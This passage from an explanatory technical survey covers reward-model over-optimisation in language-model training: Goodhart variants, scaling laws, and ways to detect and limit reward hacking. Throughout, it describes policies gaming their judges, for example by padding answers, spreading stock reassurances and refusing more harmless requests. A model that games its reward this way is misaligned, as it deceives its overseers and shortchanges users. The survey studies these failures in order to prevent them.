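Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-*n* searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each reinforcement learning step builds on the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A safe limit in nats for one method is therefore a poor guide to the safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold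 reward against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in many settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rubric rewards.

### The effects of model size and data

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. With a larger preference model, the policy therefore improves for longer, though not much faster at first.

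More comparisons also helped, although the effect on α and β was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons reduced the loss more than repeated ones did. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Malik and colleagues later found that more than one pass can help with much larger models and datasets. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

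The size of the policy affected over-optimisation less than the researchers expected. They optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to show whether this holds for much larger policies.

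### Selection on noise

Some of the gap between proxy and gold reward would exist even if the preference model made only random errors. Suppose each proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The responses with the highest proxy scores are partly better and partly luckier. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score *x* is

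*x* × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 4. The gap between the proxy score and the expected gold reward grows as the proxy score rises. But the expected gold reward still rises, because it is a fixed positive fraction of the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot explain a decline.

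Selection on noise is called regressional Goodhart, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone. It is one of four versions of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes all four, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In another version, extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a preference model may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main reason for the decline they measured.

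Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their laws might break down for models that could. Policies are now far more capable, so developers should be cautious about extrapolating from the 2022 curves.

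The argument about noise has an exception for heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that such errors can wipe out the whole gain even when they are independent of quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from errors, and the average quality of the selected responses falls back to its starting level, though not below it. A KL penalty may not prevent this. If some responses score at least 1,000 by mistake, a policy that produces them once in a thousand times gains about one point of average reward while moving very little from the reference policy. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, although the evidence for one was ambiguous on random text. They suspect that quality declined in the 2022 experiments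 because the preference models' errors were related to quality, with the largest errors tending to fall on worse responses.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the severity of the problem depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If the goal and the errors are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the goal still rises with the proxy, whatever the correlation between goal and errors. In the paper's other example, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

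None of this directly gives the shape of Gao's curves. When the goal and the proxy are jointly normal, the goal's expected value changes linearly with the proxy, so it cannot rise and then fall. A peak requires the relationship between errors and quality to change as the score rises. In the wifi example, the lecture hardly affects the averages until the other ways to raise the score have run out.

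### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but gave no formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a formula from a simplified model. The model resembles one that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) had used to argue that limited optimisation of a flawed objective can be valuable while extreme optimisation is catastrophic.

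The model of Aouad and colleagues has a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability *p*. A higher *p* means that comparisons collected for one prompt are more often useful for another. The policy chooses a suitable response using *M* comparisons, and its KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most *K* nats. Its expected gain in gold reward is then at most

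σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit, so extra optimisation cannot make up for a lack of data.

The proof handles the two quantities separately. For *K*, it uses an inequality from information theory that limits how far an average can move for a given KL divergence. With normally distributed rewards, it says that for any positive number *t*,

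gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

The part of the proof about data starts from the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. On average, at most 2*pM* of the compared responses suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

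Nobody has measured *p* for the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from 2022, but if it were 0.001, the logarithm would be 5.9 and the data would limit the gain to about 3.4σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit to only about 4.1σ, and doubling the original limit would take about nine trillion comparisons. Raising *p* tenfold would help as much as collecting ten times the data, so comparisons that provide information about many prompts are far more useful than narrow ones.

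A real policy may fall well short of this limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen dataset and preference model can come within a constant factor of it, but their proof requires *p*√(2*M*) to be at least 4, which means at least eight million comparisons when *p* = 0.001. The formula also doesn't predict a decline in gold reward. The preference model in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, so its scores are right on average and optimising them does no harm. The peak and fall seen in practice come from preference models that are overconfident about responses unlike those in their data.

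To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any *n* and checked how well different functions of *M* fitted these peaks. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, log *M* 99.0 per cent, √*M* 80.3 per cent and *M* itself 57.1 per cent. Returns clearly diminish fast, but the first two results are too close to show which function is better. For the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fitted best when the labels had no noise. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, √(log *M*) explained about 95 or 96 per cent of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

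Aouad and colleagues increased *M* by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning.

### The part of the chain that a gold model leaves out

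In both sets of experiments, the gold model played the judge's role by supplying the labels. The curves measure the gap between the judge and the preference model, but not whether the judge read the principles correctly or whether the principles expressed what their writers wanted. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

The omission can matter, as in their example question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With *n* = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the extra optimisation had improved the answer by the gold model's standard.

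The same would happen with the wifi request if the judge preferred harsh lectures. A gold model standing in for that judge would score the policy higher as it grew harsher. Human raters can catch such an error because they don't depend on the judge, but appearances can mislead them too. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it.

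## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

An error in the preference model's scores does no damage until the policy writes responses that score higher because of it. A developer therefore has to examine the starting policy as well as the scores to predict which error will do damage first.

### Predicting the first flaw a policy will exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests such a prediction with judges of mathematics answers, in GRPO runs where the judge's verdict was the only reward. The researchers followed 14 patterns of answer that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges accept as correct. For each pattern, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The pattern's exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of responses per step, which gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at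 the start of training.

The policy learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest error rate in only 6 of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. The policy can learn only from mistaken rewards it receives, and it learned to exploit these patterns after roughly 200 to 800 such rewards.

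The same calculation can be adapted to a preference model, by counting how often it scores a flawed response above the average for its prompt when people would not. Suppose a step has 2,000 responses. The harsh lecture makes up 0.1 per cent of them and the preference model overrates it 90 per cent of the time, so its exposure is 1.8. A stock sentence of reassurance appears in 2 per cent of responses and the model overrates those 30 per cent of the time, for an exposure of 12. The reassurance would probably spread first, even though the preference model handles it far better. (These numbers are illustrative.)

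The experiments were artificial in that the researchers planted the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data in all but three of the main runs, because the untouched policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Such an audit also covers only patterns that somebody has thought of, and it predicts only which of them will spread first. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later took over.

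When the researchers blocked the pattern that had dominated an earlier run, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in that run. The choice of prompts mattered more than blocking a pattern, since exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On those problems, an undeserved reward was often the only reward in its group, so GRPO gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. An audit should therefore include plenty of prompts that the starting policy answers badly.

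### Attacking the criteria in advance

A developer can also search for flaws deliberately. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for rubrics written by a language model. An attacker model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds.

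The finished rubrics were 77.1 per cent accurate at identifying the better of two responses across nine test sets, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one go and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy was 72.8 per cent when the loop used responses written without trying to cheat the rubric, so much of the gain came from trying to cheat it. Policies trained on the finished rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The loop should also work for a preference model, with new comparisons in place of revised criteria, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on rubrics.

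### Several preference models instead of one

If preference models make different mistakes, combining their scores should reduce the reward a policy can gain by exploiting any one mistake. The usual ensemble is a set of models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Suppose five such models score two responses to the wifi request as follows.

| | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
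|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Harsh lecture | 2.0, 1.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

The average score can't separate the refusal from the lecture, because two models badly overrate the lecture. The minimum score and the variance penalty both favour the refusal. Before either is used, the models' scores need a common zero point, because the comparisons do not set one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) sets it by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

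*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports tests of the two cautious methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, with five models and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In best-of-*n* sampling, neither method showed any over-optimisation up to *n* = 12,500, while the plain average did. In PPO, both methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A single preference model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

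Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. They trained 25 reward models per task, from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, but no ensemble corrected the errors that all its members shared. Summaries still became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality, and assistants still overused formulaic layouts.

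Later work supports the more cautious view. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically that averaging helps because it brings the proxy closer to the gold reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that averaging cancels only the errors peculiar to one judge. Errors that the judges share remain, and they can't be detected by looking for disagreement between the judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy rewarded by several evaluators still collapsed late in training, with its reward rising as its accuracy in mathematics fell.

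This limitation is especially relevant to training on principles, because all the preference models learn from one judge's labels. An ensemble protects against errors from fitting the models but not against errors in the labels. If the judge rates responses that lecture the user too highly, every model in the ensemble will learn to do the same.

Weight averaging is a variant that needs less compute. It averages the parameters of several preference models to make one, so only that one has to run during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combined preference models from successive rounds of training and found that neither averaging the weights nor averaging the scores clearly beat using the newest model alone. Ensembles did improve substantially when the preference models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, though both sizes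 are tiny by current standards.

### What to watch during the run

Besides the preference score, a developer needs other measurements from the same checkpoints.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A stronger judge's verdicts on the same responses | They level off or fall while the preference score rises |
| People's comparisons of a sample of responses | People prefer an earlier checkpoint |
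| Average length | Responses grow without getting better, or reach the length limit |
| The most common opening and closing sentences | One sentence spreads across unrelated requests |
| Refusals of harmless requests | The rate climbs |
| KL divergence | It grows faster than it did earlier in the run |

The stronger judge should come from a different model family and should not be used in training. It can use far more compute per response than the preference model because it runs only at checkpoints.

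Checkpoints need to be close together because reward hacking can spread quickly once it starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge's scores and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. They dated the onset to when the gap between the rewards with and without the bias was widening and a growing share of high-scoring responses exploited the bias. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings and never began in the other two. Once it began, it usually spread quickly within 100 steps.

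The policy began exploiting a shortcut sooner when the shortcut tended to accompany good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words at step 116, but didn't exploit a bonus for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, until step 478. Habits that look harmless because they occur in good responses therefore deserve early attention.

### Two judges in rubric-based training

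The clearest recent measurements come from training on rubrics, where a judge scores each criterion directly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three checkers rejected.

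| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, all three checkers judged most of the credit the policy was newly earning to be undeserved. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy was still improving at the end of training.

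Using a strong judge did not fully prevent over-optimisation. On medical questions, the three checkers preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubric's weighting explains this, since 90 per cent of the weight rewarded something for being present and only 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. Their evidence is only correlational, but anyone writing a constitution can easily count how many of its principles reward content and how many penalise errors or unwanted content.

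They also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy answers prompts with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to behave as if it had read the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

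*Rubric Dropout* describes similar runs in which a stronger judge, costing twenty times as much as the training judge, also scored the policy every 20 steps. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then, the policy was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all its science answers reached the length limit.

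The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, omitting the same ones for every response in a group. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns no reward on the many steps that omit that criterion. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
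|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak, so a developer who stops near the peak gains only a point or two from it. It is more useful to someone who can't tell where the peak is. Leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria made the results slightly worse than leaving out none. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could keep rewarding the same trick. Each condition had only one run.

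The method cannot be applied directly to the 2022 procedure, because the preference model combines the principles into a single score before reinforcement learning starts. Varying the criteria during the run would require a separate score for each principle.

### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint where the trusted measurements were best. It needs no change to the algorithm, but it is only as reliable as those measurements.

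Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping. In their PPO runs, the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point that an unpenalised run also passed through. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance with no measurable gain in gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warned that the result might be sensitive to their settings.

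It seems to depend on the setting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods after tuning each one. The first three columns show how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. The last column shows accuracy on school mathematics when a small language model judged the answers during training.

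| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | Mathematics (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with a moving reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The preference results already include early stopping, so the KL penalty had an effect here beyond that of early stopping. When a program checked the mathematics answers instead, the penalty lowered the smallest policy's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. This fits the recent practice of dropping the penalty for checkable rewards, where there is less risk of over-optimisation.

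The method in the fourth row periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. In an earlier summarising experiment, this raised one small policy's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, but it shows no consistent advantage here.

Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the gradient, which the algorithm uses to update the policy. This steers training towards flatter regions of the score. The rationale is that a sharp peak, where a trivial change to a response loses most of the reward, is probably an error, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly. The size of the gradient is also worth logging, since without a penalty it rose as the policy began to exploit the mathematics judge. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method could favour an error that is broad and flat. A judge's general bias towards long answers might be one. In their preference experiments,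 the same model supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the results show how well a policy satisfied that judge.

Two other papers describe limits of the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge that limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. *ARMOR* (2026) examined the phase of long runs when over-optimisation begins and found that, at a coefficient of 1.0, the penalty restrained helpful and harmful changes alike.

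When the reward is a learned preference score, the sensible default is to combine a moderate KL penalty with early stopping. The penalty slows the decline in quality from over-optimisation, which leaves more checkpoints near peak quality to choose from.

### When the preference model has gone stale

Once the policy has moved far from its starting point, it produces responses unlike any in the comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may not lead to the best policy. A preference model that can't represent the true reward exactly fits it best on responses like those in its training data, and the policy moves away from such responses during reinforcement learning.

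The direct remedy is to sample new pairs from the current policy, label them and refit the preference model. Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold model as the labeller. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at that distance. Training each new preference model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

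Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had over-optimised, partly because their responses had lost variety. In the third and fourth rounds, these policies' average gold reward never rose above zero. Developers therefore can't count on a better preference model to repair a policy that has already over-optimised.

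An AI judge can label new comparisons cheaply, but training on them corrects only the preference model's errors in predicting that judge's verdicts, not errors in the verdicts themselves. Wolf and colleagues could not observe their labeller's mistakes because they also used the labeller to measure quality.

### Reading a training log

The following log is invented. A stronger judge compares each checkpoint's responses with the starting policy's on 500 prompts.

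| Step | KL (nats) | Preference score | Wins against starting policy | Average words | Responses ending with the same reassurance | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 120 | 1% | 6% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 126 | 1% | 6% |
| 200 | 8 | 0.8 | 67% | 134 | 2% | 6% |
| 300 | 18 | 1.2 | 70% | 151 | 9% | 8% |
| 400 | 32 | 1.5 | 69% | 188 | 31% | 12% |
| 500 | 50 | 1.9 | 61% | 237 | 64% | 19% |

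The preference score rises steadily, so it doesn't indicate when to stop training. Step 500 is clearly too late, because the win rate has fallen nine points from its peak. Step 400 has nearly the best win rate, but almost a third of its responses end with the same sentence, and it refuses twice as many harmless requests as the starting policy. Such repetition barely affects comparisons on single prompts.

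That leaves steps 200 and 300. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between 67 and 70 per cent may be chance. The developer asks people to compare the two checkpoints on 200 prompts, and they prefer step 300 on 48 per cent, with a margin of error of seven points. Since nothing suggests that the extra hundred steps helped, the developer keeps step 200. Its KL divergence from the starting model is less than half that of step 300, and it comes before the reassurance started to spread.

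To find the cause, the developer has the original judge compare responses from steps 200 and 500. If the judge prefers step 200 in, for example, 75 per cent of pairs, its verdicts are sound but the preference model no longer predicts them. The developer then labels new pairs that include responses from step 500, refits the preference model on the old and new comparisons, and restarts reinforcement learning from the supervised model. If the judge prefers step 500, new labels from it would repeat the mistake, so the developer has to reword the principles or replace the judge before labelling more pairs.

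## Doing without a separate preference model

A preference model only predicts which responses the judge would favour, so a developer has to decide whether it is worth having. The developer could instead take the reward from the judge itself, train a preference model that explains its scores, or train the policy directly on the comparisons.

The main argument for a separate preference model is that it scores responses with little compute, using one short pass for each. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and labelling that many in both orders takes about 366,000 calls to the judge. A GRPO run with eight responses to each of their 1.28 million reinforcement learning prompts would need more than ten million calls if the judge scored every response.

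The preference model also averages out noise in individual verdicts. Because it stays fixed during the reinforcement learning run, a developer can test it beforehand and compare scores across checkpoints.

However, a separate preference model adds its own errors to the judge's. It becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those in the comparisons. It also returns a number without a reason, so a developer who finds that a harsh lecture scored 2.0 has to guess why.

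### Letting the judge score each response

Lee and colleagues call their version direct RLAIF. The judge gets one response and instructions for rating it from 1 to 10. The program reads the probability the judge assigns to each rating, normalises the ten probabilities to sum to 1, and uses them to calculate a weighted average rating. It then rescales this average to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

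The weighting keeps differences that a plain rating would lose. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities to two refusals of the wifi request (the numbers are illustrative).

| | Rating 6 | Rating 7 | Rating 8 | Weighted rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence refusal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.27 |
| Refusal that explains the legal risk | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.36 |

The most likely rating is 7 for both, so a plain rating would give the policy no reason to prefer either one.

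Lee and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using the smallest PaLM 2 model as the policy and an instruction-tuned version of the same size as the judge. They trained one policy on the judge's direct ratings and another using a preference model fitted to the same judge's comparisons. Human raters preferred the direct-rating policy's summaries to the other policy's 60 per cent of the time. They preferred the direct-rating policy to the supervised starting model 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the preference-model policy. In the helpfulness test, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the policy trained on direct ratings beat the starting policy in 66 per cent of comparisons.

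Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage: the judge's scores reach the policy without passing through another model, and the reward does not become outdated as the policy changes. The experiment cannot separate these. A third possible reason is position bias, which was strong when the small judge compared summaries but cannot affect a judge that rates one response at a time. The preference model may therefore have done worse mainly because its labels were bad, and the advantage might be smaller with a strong judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods directly only on summaries, so the 60 per cent figure is weak evidence about harmlessness.

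### Rules and rubrics as the reward

OpenAI had already used a language model's grades as part of the reward in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke their safety policy into true-or-false propositions about a response, such as whether it contains judgemental language or disallowed content. A language model grades each proposition, and rules specify which combinations are better. In a simplified rule for requests that call for a firm refusal, a short apology with a statement that the model can't comply gets 7 points. A response loses a point for each undesirable quality, and a refusal that contains disallowed content gets 1 point. Like Lyu and Rahmani's rules, this one gives no extra credit for explaining the refusal.

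OpenAI's researchers fitted a reward function to these rankings, using only the graded propositions as inputs. During PPO, the program combines this safety reward with the score from a preference model trained only for helpfulness, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. If the helpfulness model scored a hacking app at 2.0 and a refusal at 0.5, the safety reward would have to favour the refusal by more than 1.5 to rank it higher overall. The researchers therefore alternated between fitting the weights and evaluating the combined reward.

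Several companies now appear to use similar criteria in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports suggest rubric-like criteria, but notes that these practices are often only partly documented.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. It describes models that the information company Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models. Experts listed contested issues in more than 100 countries. The team automatically generated a policy for each issue, based on the issue and a constitution, stating how a model should behave. People reviewed some of these policies. Under the policy on Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, for example, the model must not refuse merely because the subject is politically sensitive, and must not use words such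 as "barbaric". An adversarial testing tool then generated questions designed to provoke violations, and a judge scored the answers against the policy. The reward also penalised refusing to engage.

This reward rose during training for both strongly and moderately contentious issues, but it would have risen whether the policy was improving or exploiting the judge. A separate test of political neutrality is more informative. The larger Thomson model scored 97.3 per cent, up from 51.5 per cent for the Qwen model it started from. However, Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model realigned to the team's values, scored 85.3 per cent, so other training may explain much of the gain. On adversarial safety tests, Thomson did slightly worse than the original Qwen model, scoring 93.4 per cent against 95.9.

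### Noise in a judge's scores

A judge can give the same response a different score each time, whereas a preference model normally gives it exactly the same score. In GRPO, these random differences directly affect the update.

Chen and colleagues measure the problem by having the judge score each response in a fixed sample several times. The variance of repeated scores for one response is noise. The variance across different responses to one prompt, with a single score for each, contains both noise and real differences in the judge's opinion. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the signal:

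signal-to-noise ratio = √((variance across responses − noise variance) / noise variance)

Suppose the variance is 3 across responses and 1 across repeated scores. The ratio is then √2, or about 1.4. If both variances are 1, the ratio is zero and the policy would be learning from chance variation in the scores.

The researchers found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during reinforcement learning, and they rejected judge prompts and settings where noise dominated. The test needs no human labels, but it cannot detect a judge that is consistently wrong. For example, a judge that always favours harsh lectures would have an excellent ratio. Chen and colleagues therefore use the test only as a first screen, before checking the scores against experts' opinions.

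They also found that scoring several narrow criteria worked better than asking for one overall mark, because a judge giving a single mark may weigh the qualities differently each time. For reasoning and drafting tasks, the judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and the program takes their geometric mean. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so high scores on other criteria cannot easily make up for one serious weakness. A response that is not the kind of document the user requested gets zero.

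Optimising against a judge is still risky. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, policies trained on rubrics exploited weak judges, a problem that Gaebler and colleagues also mention. The Thomson runs had no KL penalty either, so they relied heavily on the design of the rewards.

### Training a model to follow principles it has not seen

Unlike an ordinary preference model, a constitution judge can apply different principles to each prompt. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, used this to train models to follow whatever principles appear in their instructions. They paired each training prompt with a random selection from 125 principles. The policy wrote a draft, criticised it against those principles and, if necessary, revised it.

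The judge compared responses instead of rating them. It compared the revision with the draft. On its own, this would have encouraged the policy to write a bad draft and then fix it, so the judge also compared the draft with the untrained model's answer. The GRPO reward combined these results with a ranking of the group's responses and with checks on format and length.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a replication of the 2022 method about 77 per cent of the time on principles held out of training. The result is weak evidence about the preference model's contribution, because the new model also wrote a critique before its final answer and was trained specifically to handle unfamiliar principles, whereas the replication had learned a fixed set.

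Bell and colleagues checked their evaluation judge against 162 human annotators on comparisons between the trained model and two prompting methods. The annotators' majority vote favoured the trained model in 85.3 per cent of comparisons and the judge favoured it in 91.3 per cent, so the judge may have been slightly biased towards the trained model.

The researchers also tested whether the gains came from a stronger judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model using its own untrained version as the judge, and compared the trained model's answers with those the untrained model gave when prompted to critique and revise.

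| Training | Wins against explicit prompting |
|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 64.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the untrained model as judge | 79.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a stronger judge | 86.9% |

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning therefore did not need a stronger judge. A larger model had written most of the examples for the supervised stage, but all three shared that stage.

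### Preference models that write out their reasons

A developer can instead keep a trained preference model but have it write out its reasoning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It reads a request and one or more responses, writes principles suited to that request, critiques each response against them, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

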